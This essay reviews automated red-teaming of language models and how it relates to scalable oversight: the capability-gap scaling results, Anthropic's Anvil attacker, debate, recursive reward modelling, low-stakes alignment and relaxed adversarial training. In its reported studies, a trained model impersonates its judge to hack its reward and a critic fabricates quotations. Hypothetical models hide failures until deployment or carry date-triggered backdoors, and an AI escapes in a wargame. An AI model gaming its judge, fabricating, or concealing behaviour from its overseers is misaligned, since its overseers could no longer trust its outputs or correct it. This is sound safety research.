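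Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used models as attackers to vary the ability of both attacker and target. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four attack methods that imitate human testers. For each of 50 harmful requests, an attacker had up to 25 attempts and succeeded if any of them worked. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

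An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, and then fell rapidly once the target was ahead. To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out the scale near 0 and 1. The capability gap is then

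δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For each target, they fit a straight line of the form logit(attack success rate) = a + bδ. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve.

The strongest attacker scored about 0.62, which puts it 0.90 behind a target that scores 0.80, measured in log-odds. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 0.898, which is 0.79 ahead of the same target but 0.77 behind one that scores 0.95. They forecast that human red-teaming will become steadily less effective as models improve, and the same would happen to any attacker whose ability stays fixed.

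The forecast for people is shaky because an exam score is a crude measure of skill at attacking. An attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with those in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues also note that people have found some effective strategies that automated systems do not find on their own. People may therefore remain useful longer than the curve suggests, especially for finding new kinds of attack.

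However, a developer can test each new model with another model that is at least as capable, instead of using a fixed attacker. This keeps the gap near zero or above. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers were highly effective under those conditions, so their results support the third premise as long as the developer keeps upgrading the attacker.

Their experiment used the closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic only as targets, and all the attackers were weaker open models, so there was no evenly matched contest between leading models. The researchers had removed the attackers' safety training because models with that training often refuse to red-team. A company can do the same to its own model, but an outside tester usually can't, and may have to use an open model that is well behind the target.

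A target's resistance to attack also depends on more than its ability. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their exam scores, and Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety tuning can protect a model against stronger attackers. AgenticRed's attacks likewise worked far better on GPT-5.2 than on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The ability gap between attacker and target may predict attack success fairly well within one family of models but much less well across companies.

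The main difficulty for oversight is interpreting a falling attack success rate. Suppose the website upgrades its recipe assistant, and the rate drops from 8% to 1%. The new assistant may be better at respecting allergies. Or it may have become more capable than the attacker model, which can no longer construct the conversations that would expose the assistant's mistakes. The curve leads us to expect a drop in the second case even if real users run into as many failures as before. A developer can check by trying a stronger attacker, but she may not have one for her most capable model.

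### Anvil against human testers

Anthropic has since tried a leading model as the attacker. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), describes Anvil, a system Anthropic presented in November 2026. Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel against a target model and its classifiers, the separate models that screen for dangerous content. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, and Claude adapts its requests to the replies.

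Anvil was developed because attackers can spend months on a model after its release, while the developer has only hours or days to test it beforehand. Human testers had also begun to struggle. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, they worked a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

Anthropic had reported the main comparison in October. It covered 24 combinations of the eight questions from Anthropic's bounties and three generations of classifiers. The automated system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial in aggregate than those from the bounties, which was the test Anthropic had set.

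The 24 combinations are not fully independent, because they reuse the same eight questions. The human standard was also low for half the questions, where the testers in that one bounty found nothing of note. Anvil has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, so if the human testers could not see those scores, some of its advantage came from better access. Still, Anvil is useful because it never did worse than the best human submission, and Anthropic can run it again whenever it changes a classifier.

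The results in cybersecurity were just as lopsided. Anthropic counted an attempt as a success only if the target completed an entire simulated attack without triggering its safeguards. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find the first success in each. A team of outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported success in 11. Anthropic checked the records and found that nine of those successes had relied on a second model with weaker safeguards or none, so only two met its definition.

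A third set of tests concerned hidden reasoning, which a model produces before it answers and Anthropic does not show to users. Anvil found a first substantial leak of this reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. That is about 235 times as many, but the ratio compares only two first successes, and luck can greatly affect how soon a first success comes. The experts took a little over 27 hours, or roughly one request a second, so they were presumably using scripts of their own. Counting requests also leaves out the computing power that Claude used to think of each one.

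A more reliable figure is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time the experts' count reached 102,200. In this test, Anvil was faster and covered more tasks than the experts, but the worst leaks each side found were about equally severe.

These results strongly support the premise that people cannot test enough by themselves. They also support the premise that attackers keep pace, at least within one company, because Anvil generally succeeded more often when running on a stronger version of Claude. That success depends on Anthropic being willing to switch off the attacker's own safeguards. When left on, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% of them at the first request.

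The evidence bears less on the other two premises. In the cybersecurity tests, success meant something like reading a protected piece of text, which a program can confirm. Anthropic chose tasks where failures are easy to check, so the results don't show whether failures are easy to check in general. The repairs Anthropic tested with Anvil were improvements to classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, so they provide little evidence about training the model itself on the failures.

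Anvil also looked for misuse, where a person wants something harmful and the model supplies it. A supervisor worried about misalignment wants to know what the model does when nobody is pushing it toward harm. Being good at finding misuse may help with finding misalignment, but Anthropic's comparison did not test that.

People still chose the questions, decided how severe a leak had to be to count, and checked the experts' claims. Computing power replaced most of the labour of searching, which was the scarcest part of the work.

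### How many failures the search misses

The conclusion that computing power can substitute for human attention also depends on the search finding most of the failures that matter. Speed is poor evidence for this, because a search can find its first failure in minutes and still miss nearly all the others.

Anthropic's own figures show how misleading a failed search can be. Before Anvil, its best automated system succeeded on 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks. A developer relying on that system alone would have concluded that the safeguards held on the other 49. Anvil, with a similar budget, succeeded on 118, so the older system had missed ways to beat the safeguards on at least 43 of those 49 tasks. Nobody knows whether a successor to Anvil would succeed on the remaining six.

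The comparison of strategies supports the same conclusion. Anthropic sampled the biology attacks from human testers and Anvil and had Claude sort them into 54 types. Thirty types appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample and six only in Anvil's. Anvil was more effective by other measures. It had higher average scores on 21 of the 30 shared types, and the types only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those only humans used. But Anvil missed a third of the types, which Anthropic found only because human testers had used them.

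The overlap between two partly independent searches can give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many animals in the next catch already have marks. People used 48 types of strategy and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common, so the estimated total is 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58. Together they found 54, which would leave only about four types undiscovered.

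The true number is probably higher. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every type is equally easy to find, but both searches are likely to find the easy types first, and researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from. Both of these increase the overlap and lower the estimate. Each type may also cover many separate failures. A second search of a different kind is still useful for making this estimate, which may be a better reason to keep human testers than the number of failures they find.

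A longer search helps, but there may be no obvious point to stop. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier research in which attack success followed a power law in the number of attempts, so it kept rising with more attempts. Anthropic measures its classifiers by how many requests Anvil needs before half its sessions get a substantial leak. For Claude Opus 5.5, successive improvements raised this from 2,631 requests to 9,003. A tester who stopped at 3,000 requests would correctly see a great improvement, but might wrongly conclude that the leaks had nearly gone.

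OpenAI's idea of adversarial testing addresses this problem more directly. If a developer plants 50 failures and her pipeline finds 40, she can estimate how many it misses, which she can't do with ordinary red-teaming. Anthropic has released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. In January 2026 it reported that its audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. Estimates from planted failures are only good if those failures are about as hard to find as accidental ones, and overt sabotage is presumably among the easiest to notice.

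## What the proposal takes from debate and recursive evaluation

The premise behind automated red-teaming, that a concrete failure is easier to check than to foresee, goes back to debate and recursive reward modelling. In these two proposals from 2018, one model raises specific objections to another model's work, so that a person has less to judge. Debate also has theorems behind it and has been tested in a fair number of experiments, but it is not obvious that the theorems or the experimental results carry over to a search for inputs that make a model fail.

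### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game for two models and a human judge. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither model has a reason to let the other's mistakes pass. The judging is mainly for training. Once the models have learned from enough games, a user can take an answer without a debate.

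"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models, Alice and Bob, debating where a user should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would have to cover beaches, the weather in each month and every other destination, but the judge only has to settle the last point in dispute. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a model that abandons its line of argument loses.

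Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. Their best illustration is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and the judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is correct, she can give correct counts for both halves, and Bob has no error to point to. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, which again requires a false count. After about 30 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check.

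### What the theorem assumes

For the general result, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that longer questions don't take it unmanageably longer. By itself, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and H only has to check it, the class grows to NP, which includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to mark. With an opponent in the game, Alice wins on question q if

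∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

that is, if she has a statement x that H still accepts after any reply y that Bob could make. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one such problem.

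The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly and have as much computing power as they need. It also assumes that H judges the final point correctly, whereas a person may be biased or unable to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakens the assumption about computing power but keeps the one about the judge. In its version of the game, the model arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected score whatever its opponent does, even if it can do only a limited amount of computation.

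Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images instead of language. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two players saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true label and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six. In those games, the liar had to commit to one false label at the start. When the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge made any mistake, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

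### Evaluators that help train the next model

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts from a common way of training models. A user rates outcomes, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and another model learns to produce outcomes with high predicted ratings. This works only while the user can tell a good outcome from a bad one. The paper proposes first training an agent on tasks the user can evaluate, then using it to help her evaluate a second, more capable agent, and so on. To help her evaluate an agent that writes novels, other agents might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, all of which are easier than writing a novel.

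Leike has explained the idea with a simpler case. One model proposes a plan, and a second model names the plan's largest weakness. A person then decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and passes or fails the plan on that basis rather than assessing it as a whole. If the owner of the cookery website wants to publish users' recipes, the first model might propose accepting any recipe that carries an allergen label. The second might object that nobody checks the labels. The owner may not know how to design such a system, but she can find out whether anyone checks the labels and decide how much it matters.

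If the verdict is a plain pass or fail, the first model wins when the plan passes and the second wins when it doesn't. This is again the formula for a two-round debate, with x as the plan and y as the weakness. The plan should pass only if it holds up against every weakness the second model could have named, but the person has seen just one. A bad plan passes if the second model overlooks a fatal problem and names a small one instead.

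Leike and colleagues recognised this difficulty and wrote that the breakdown of an evaluation must be exhaustive, because the next agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. As one remedy, they suggested having one agent propose the breakdown and another look for omissions, but this also needs a good critic. They left open whether small mistakes by one agent grow into larger ones in the next.

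Automated red-teaming fits Leike's example closely. The target model corresponds to the plan, and the attacker model shows a weakness by producing a conversation that goes wrong. The developer then judges that one conversation instead of the whole model. A developer who uses last year's model to attack this year's also follows the recursive part of the proposal.

### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

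The simplest way to test the idea is to give human evaluators critiques that a model has written. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that labellers with this help found more flaws in answers and took only slightly longer. Most of the flaws they recorded drew on a model critique, and they edited only 15.3% of those critiques. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but the labellers also found more major and critical ones. The low editing rate might mean that the critiques were good or that the labellers accepted them too readily. The model had also learned from the same pool of labellers, so it may well have shared some of their blind spots.

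According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the same research found that larger models' answers are harder to criticise, but that these models are also better critics. This is close to the premise that attackers improve along with their targets.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging a critique is easier still if judging an answer is easier than producing one. They gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, participants who answered from scratch scored 66.3%. Those who compared two earlier answers scored 82.5%, and those who also had two critiques of the answers scored 90.6%. A further level of critique raised the score to 93.8%, a gain of two questions.

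Part of this improvement comes from adding more people. A participant at the 90.6% stage builds on the work of four others, and a majority vote among five people who answered independently scored 81.8%. The critiques therefore seem to add about nine points on this test. On the other tests, the equivalent gain was about two to five points.

The more relevant trial used questions on which a model did better than the participants. On difficult mathematics, participants scored 43.8% alone, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.3%. Participants scored 68.8% when they saw two of the model's answers and 70.3% when they also saw its critiques. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered the score to 65.6%. So people could improve on a stronger model, but nearly all the benefit came from seeing its answers.

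Models were poor at criticising themselves. Wen and colleagues showed a smaller Qwen model two of its own answers to questions it often got wrong. When only one answer was right, the model chose it 55.5% of the time, and when both were wrong, it recovered the right answer only 1.1% of the time. These are 2024 models, and newer ones are surely better, but an automated judge that shares the target's misconceptions would have the same trouble.

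### Does an opponent help the judge?

Debate experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer to defend. This is a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for something false half the time. Against the harder baseline of a judge that answered alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed. Debate may have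 done little more than give the judge information it lacked.

Elasky and colleagues removed both complications. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. The baseline was a consultant that defended its own solution. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions.

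In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on a critic. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so most of the benefit came from a single objection. For a program, a good objection can be an input on which the program gives the wrong output, which makes debate almost the same activity as red-teaming.

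Debate can also make human judges more accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two claims. Consultancy produced no improvement. With weighted votes among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

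Debate had mixed results with the weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. These results are awkward for automated red-teaming, which saves the most labour when a model does the judging.

### What happens under training

In most of these experiments, the debaters had no chance to learn what persuades a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to write solutions to mathematics problems as Alice and criticise them as Bob. A fixed, weaker Gemini model decided whether Alice's final answer was right, and its votes set the rewards.

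Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. She inserted comments that impersonated it, and 60% of the way through training she was doing so almost every time. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then stayed near its peak. Training against the real answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

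Bob needed restraining as well. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A word limit fixed this but kept him from explaining subtle errors. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solutions. They think that models trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. An attacker model trained against a fixed judge has the same incentive, as was already clear from the attackers that Beutel and colleagues trained.

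A judge may also fall further behind as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They gave each model an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each role and compared these ratings with its general rating on a public leaderboard. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher, allowing for intermediate models that each oversee the next.

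| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the other games', but barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. More encouragingly, better models were better judges, but hardly any better at misleading judges when they debated. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. That game is the closest of the four to red-teaming, because the overseer has to find a fault that nobody has pointed out. It is still only a rough guide, since a red-teamer can try out inputs instead of judging a program by inspection.

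The calculation also bears on the question Leike and colleagues left open about accumulating mistakes. A chain of overseers works only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities of success multiply. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time.

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Anthropic already uses automated red-teaming routinely, so if it counts as scalable oversight, it has gone further in practice than the methods it borrows from.

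### Why the theorems do not cover a search

The shared idea is that an adversary turns a hard judgment into a smaller one.

| Method | The hard judgment | What the adversary supplies | The smaller judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Is this answer true? | A disputed step in the argument | Does that step hold? |
| Recursive reward modelling, in Leike's example | Is this plan good? | The plan's largest weakness | Is the weakness real and serious? |
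| Model-written critique | Is this answer good? | A list of flaws | Does each flaw exist? |
| Automated red-teaming | Does this model behave well? | A test that the model seems to fail | Is this reply a failure? |

In every row, the smaller judgment can replace the larger one only if the adversary has found what matters. Debate's theorems give some reason to expect this for the truth of one answer, because a liar has to keep committing to further claims. When Alice gives a false count of the primes, she has to say how many are in each half, so Bob can look in a half where her count is wrong. The recipe assistant makes no such commitments. Its safe reply to one message about soup implies nothing about its reply to the next, so the attacker can't rule out half of the remaining inputs at a time.

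A developer could turn the whole question into a debate about whether the assistant ever suggests nuts to a user who can't eat them. Alice answers that it never does, and Bob wins if he can produce a conversation in which it does. The judge's job is then easy, and the theorem applies if the judge can run the assistant and check its reply in polynomial time. But the theorem assumes perfect play, which for Bob means finding a failing conversation whenever one exists. The developer has no assurance that her attacker model can do this. The results for debaters with limited computing power don't obviously help, because Bob would still need an efficient way to find the conversation.

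Irving and colleagues wrote that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues" and that developers would need other methods alongside it.

### The gaps in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need if debate were its main support. Their imagined system is a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

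1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share does not grow much during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. The second could fail because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Under the usual rules, a dishonest debater can win with one. Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid this with a newer protocol in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each. Systematic errors by human judges would also undermine the second claim. For the third, Buhl and colleagues would keep holding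 debates about the model's work while it is in use, and keep retraining it on the results. They do not think anyone could make a strong case along these lines with current techniques.

Red-teaming could help with some of this. To check for exploration hacking, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her rewards don't drop much, she probably wasn't neglecting better strategies. Bob is then effectively an attacker model, although he attacks with arguments rather than new situations.

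Automated red-teaming has more room to help in deployment. Retraining corrects errors only after they have happened, which is too late if a single error could be catastrophic. Red-teaming could search for those errors beforehand. Buhl and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss eliciting "bad contexts", situations in which a model would answer differently than usual. They think such a method might also help generate training data that resembles deployment closely enough to limit the effects of the shift from training to deployment.

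Automated red-teaming, like debate, needs a judge. If debate training works, it removes the errors that the judge can recognise with the debaters' help, and the judge won't be able to recognise many of the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues plan for the worst case, a model that does harm specifically where the judging fails. An attacker model could elicit that behaviour, and the judge would pass it.

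Looking for inconsistency avoids part of this problem. Suppose the assistant tells one user that marzipan is safe for someone with an almond allergy and tells another that it isn't. A judge who has never heard of marzipan can see that one of the replies must be wrong. But if the assistant wrongly calls marzipan safe every time, looking for inconsistency won't reveal the error.

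## The view that red-teaming complements oversight

Suppose the cookery website's developer had a perfect judge, which could tell from any transcript whether the recipe assistant's reply was safe. She still wouldn't learn about the marzipan recipe unless someone held the conversation that leads to it. A perfect attacker model, which could draw out every reply the assistant might give, wouldn't be enough on its own either, because she would have a huge number of transcripts and no way to pick out the dangerous ones.

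On this view, red-teaming finds behaviour that is worth judging, and oversight correctly judges behaviour that someone has already seen, so getting better at one does not make up for being bad at the other.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The argument draws most on Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, which calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Most of what the recipe assistant does is low-stakes. If it starts recommending bland soups, users complain, the developer trains it on the complaints, and the only harm is a few dull dinners. Recommending a nut recipe for an allergic child is high-stakes, because retraining the assistant afterwards can't undo the harm to the child.

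When stakes are low, the developer can train on the decisions that come up and doesn't have to anticipate the tricky ones. If users start asking for different things, the assistant may do badly until further training corrects it. Each mistake does little harm, so the total harm done while the assistant adapts is small.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain it on what has happened. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that a single decision can make, assuming the system behaves well from then on. The goal is that the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, should be at most on the order of

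ρ × k × √T

The allowed loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the loss, and the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. Over a long enough period, this average becomes negligible. But k and T are both at least 1, so the formula always allows a loss of about ρ, the loss from the single worst decision. This matters little if the worst outcome is a dull dinner, but if it is a death, the assistant could kill someone and still meet the target.

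Mathematicians can prove a bound like this only for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He also assumes a perfect objective, meaning someone can say how good each decision was, which low stakes don't guarantee. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the steps. Oversight would be nearly the whole problem there, and an attacker model would add little.

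### Why a perfect judge is not enough

Daniel Ziegler's team had tried to train a story-writing system never to introduce injuries. In his AXRP interview, he divides alignment into scalable oversight and catastrophe minimisation. If scalable oversight were solved, he says, developers could correctly reward everything they saw in training. But each judgment might require many runs of an AI system or the opinions of many people, so they couldn't judge every action once the model was in use. The model would have to act correctly almost every time without those judgments, and a powerful model could do irreversible damage in a few actions.

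One might hope to manage this without a search, by having the perfect judge check a large random sample of ordinary decisions. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019, includes a calculation that shows how little this achieves. Suppose the judge sees n decisions and no failures, and the model then makes m more decisions of the same kind in deployment. If we start out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

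m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean decisions, the chance of a failure in the next million is therefore about 50%. To reduce that to 1%, the judge would have to check about 99 decisions for every one in deployment, which is infeasible for a popular model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query models billions of times a day. Hubinger's starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but even with a less pessimistic one, there would still be good reason to look for failures where they are most likely.

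The risk in this calculation depends on how many failures it takes to do irreversible harm. If it took ten, the chance of harm in the second million decisions would be about 0.1% under the same assumptions. Safeguards that limit the damage from any one action therefore reduce the need for red-teaming, though they help much less if the model chooses when to fail.

Ziegler considers that kind of deception mainly a problem of high stakes, though partly one of oversight. A model could behave perfectly in front of a perfect judge and misbehave later, and a poor judge makes things worse by rewarding a model that only looks good. He says such a model could escape notice by waiting for a clear sign that it is in real use, which an attacker model might be able to imitate. It could also fail at random, so rarely that a failure would probably not happen in training but eventually would in deployment.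 No particular input triggers these random failures, so searching through inputs doesn't help much.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested a third possibility, in which the model steers the world into a situation nobody has tested and fails there. Ziegler replied that the steering is itself unacceptable and that oversight should catch it. Oversight that detects preparations for a failure therefore leaves fewer failures for red-teaming to find.

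### Where Google DeepMind puts the search

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a company's safety plan, makes a similar division. It uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods, such as debate, that aim to judge a single input and output as well as a person could if they understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Developers then use these judgments to train the model. The search for failures belongs to a further step, robust training, in which developers look for new inputs to train on, especially informative or dangerous ones. Automated red-teaming is one of the methods listed for this step.

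Google DeepMind connects these steps to two causes of misalignment. In specification gaming, the reward signal is wrong in a way the designers did not foresee, and better verdicts can fix that. In goal misgeneralisation, the model pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. Suppose the raters correctly penalised every nut recipe they saw, but users in the training data always mentioned the allergy in their latest message. The assistant might have learned to check only the latest message. Better verdicts on the same conversations wouldn't reveal this, but a single test in which the user mentioned the allergy three messages earlier could.

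The plan uses red-teaming in two other places. For misuse, red teams check whether the safeguards are sufficient. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the testers, so Google DeepMind suggests giving the testers advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. For misalignment, a red team looks for a counterexample to an assumption that the safety argument depends on.

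Red-teaming and oversight overlap somewhat in robust training, which comes under the heading "Robust AI oversight for training and monitoring". A cheap judge model helps choose the new inputs and either scores them or passes them to a stronger overseer.

### Describing a failure without producing it

A search can also fail because the attacker can't produce an input that would trigger the failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. Until then it behaves exactly as its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. An attacker could change the dates on some newspaper articles to fake the year, but an intelligent model would probably spot other details that didn't fit. Even a perfect judge wouldn't help, because the failure never occurs during the search.

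Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano proposed and Hubinger developed, gives the attacker an easier job. The attacker only has to describe a class of situations, such as "inputs that convince the model it is 2032". Christiano calls this description a pseudo-input. An overseer, who takes the judge's role, then estimates whether the target would fail there. In Hubinger's version, the attacker looks for the description α that maximises

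P(α occurs in deployment) × P(target behaves unacceptably, given α)

and training penalises the target accordingly. The first probability keeps the attacker from winning with a description of something that will never happen. If the model is still in use in 2032, that probability is close to 1, and everything depends on the second.

To estimate the second probability, Hilton suggests giving the overseer a distribution of documents. The attacker can't predict who will be president in 2032, so it fills in the name at random, and does the same with other details it can't fake. Suppose the overseer finds three neurons inside the target that each detect a different detail, and that the target behaves badly if all three fire. If each neuron fires on one random document in 10,000, and they fire independently, all three fire on one in a trillion. A tester who tried a billion documents would have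 about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing the failure. The overseer can infer the failure from the neurons without seeing a failing document, and the developers can then train it away.

A one-in-a-trillion failure is worth worrying about here because real documents from 2032 would make all three neurons fire at once, making the failure almost certain.

In this example, the overseer has to know how often each neuron fires, whether the three are independent, and what happens when they fire together. It doesn't have to know what a convincing newspaper from 2032 looks like. For the general case, Hubinger lists what an overseer might need to find out:

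- what the target knows about the world, including knowledge that its answers don't show
- which factors its decisions depend on most
- what it would do in situations that nobody can create
- what objective it is pursuing, if it searches for ways to achieve one

This is a lot to ask. An overseer that can't find these things out should remain uncertain and decline to approve the model. That is safe, but it means an opaque model never passes. Hubinger thinks the most important condition is that developers can find a competitive model that is transparent enough to pass.

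The attacker can also set some of the target's internal activations directly, which might make the target believe it is 2032 without being shown any newspapers. Google DeepMind points out that developers would have to restrict this, or the attacker could make the target believe that the developers want the bad behaviour. For example, an assistant that believes its user loves almonds and has no allergies would be right to recommend marzipan.

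So far there is little evidence that looking inside the model works better than searching. Hilton and his colleagues tested several methods on language models with one to four layers. They defined a "catastrophe" as the model choosing one particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. Each method could use the computing power of about 100,000 model runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best methods used importance sampling, which favours inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias. The best method based on internal activations did worse than these but better than simple random sampling. It used only the final layer, and Hilton hopes for methods that use far more of the model. He expects these to be necessary eventually, because cryptography provides triggers that a model can easily recognise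 but an attacker can't feasibly produce.

Even a good estimate would not solve the oversight problem. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, assumes there is a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, but says it does not currently know how to build one with the properties it needs.

### Can search and verdict become one process?

People who count red-teaming as oversight can reply that relaxed adversarial training has already blurred the distinction, since the overseer is predicting behaviour that nobody has seen. Hubinger notes that the attacker could submit the description "an input on which the target behaves unacceptably" and leave all the work to the overseer. He argues for keeping an attacker anyway, because it can learn from its own successes and because developers can restrict its descriptions to a form that is easier to check. These are good practical reasons to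 divide the work, but they don't show that there are two separate problems.

In Hubinger's proposal, the same model acts as target, attacker and overseer, with people helping it oversee. Any improvement in the target could therefore also improve the attacker and the overseer. For example, a recipe assistant that learned more about ingredients might get better both at thinking of marzipan as a test and at recognising that it contains almonds.

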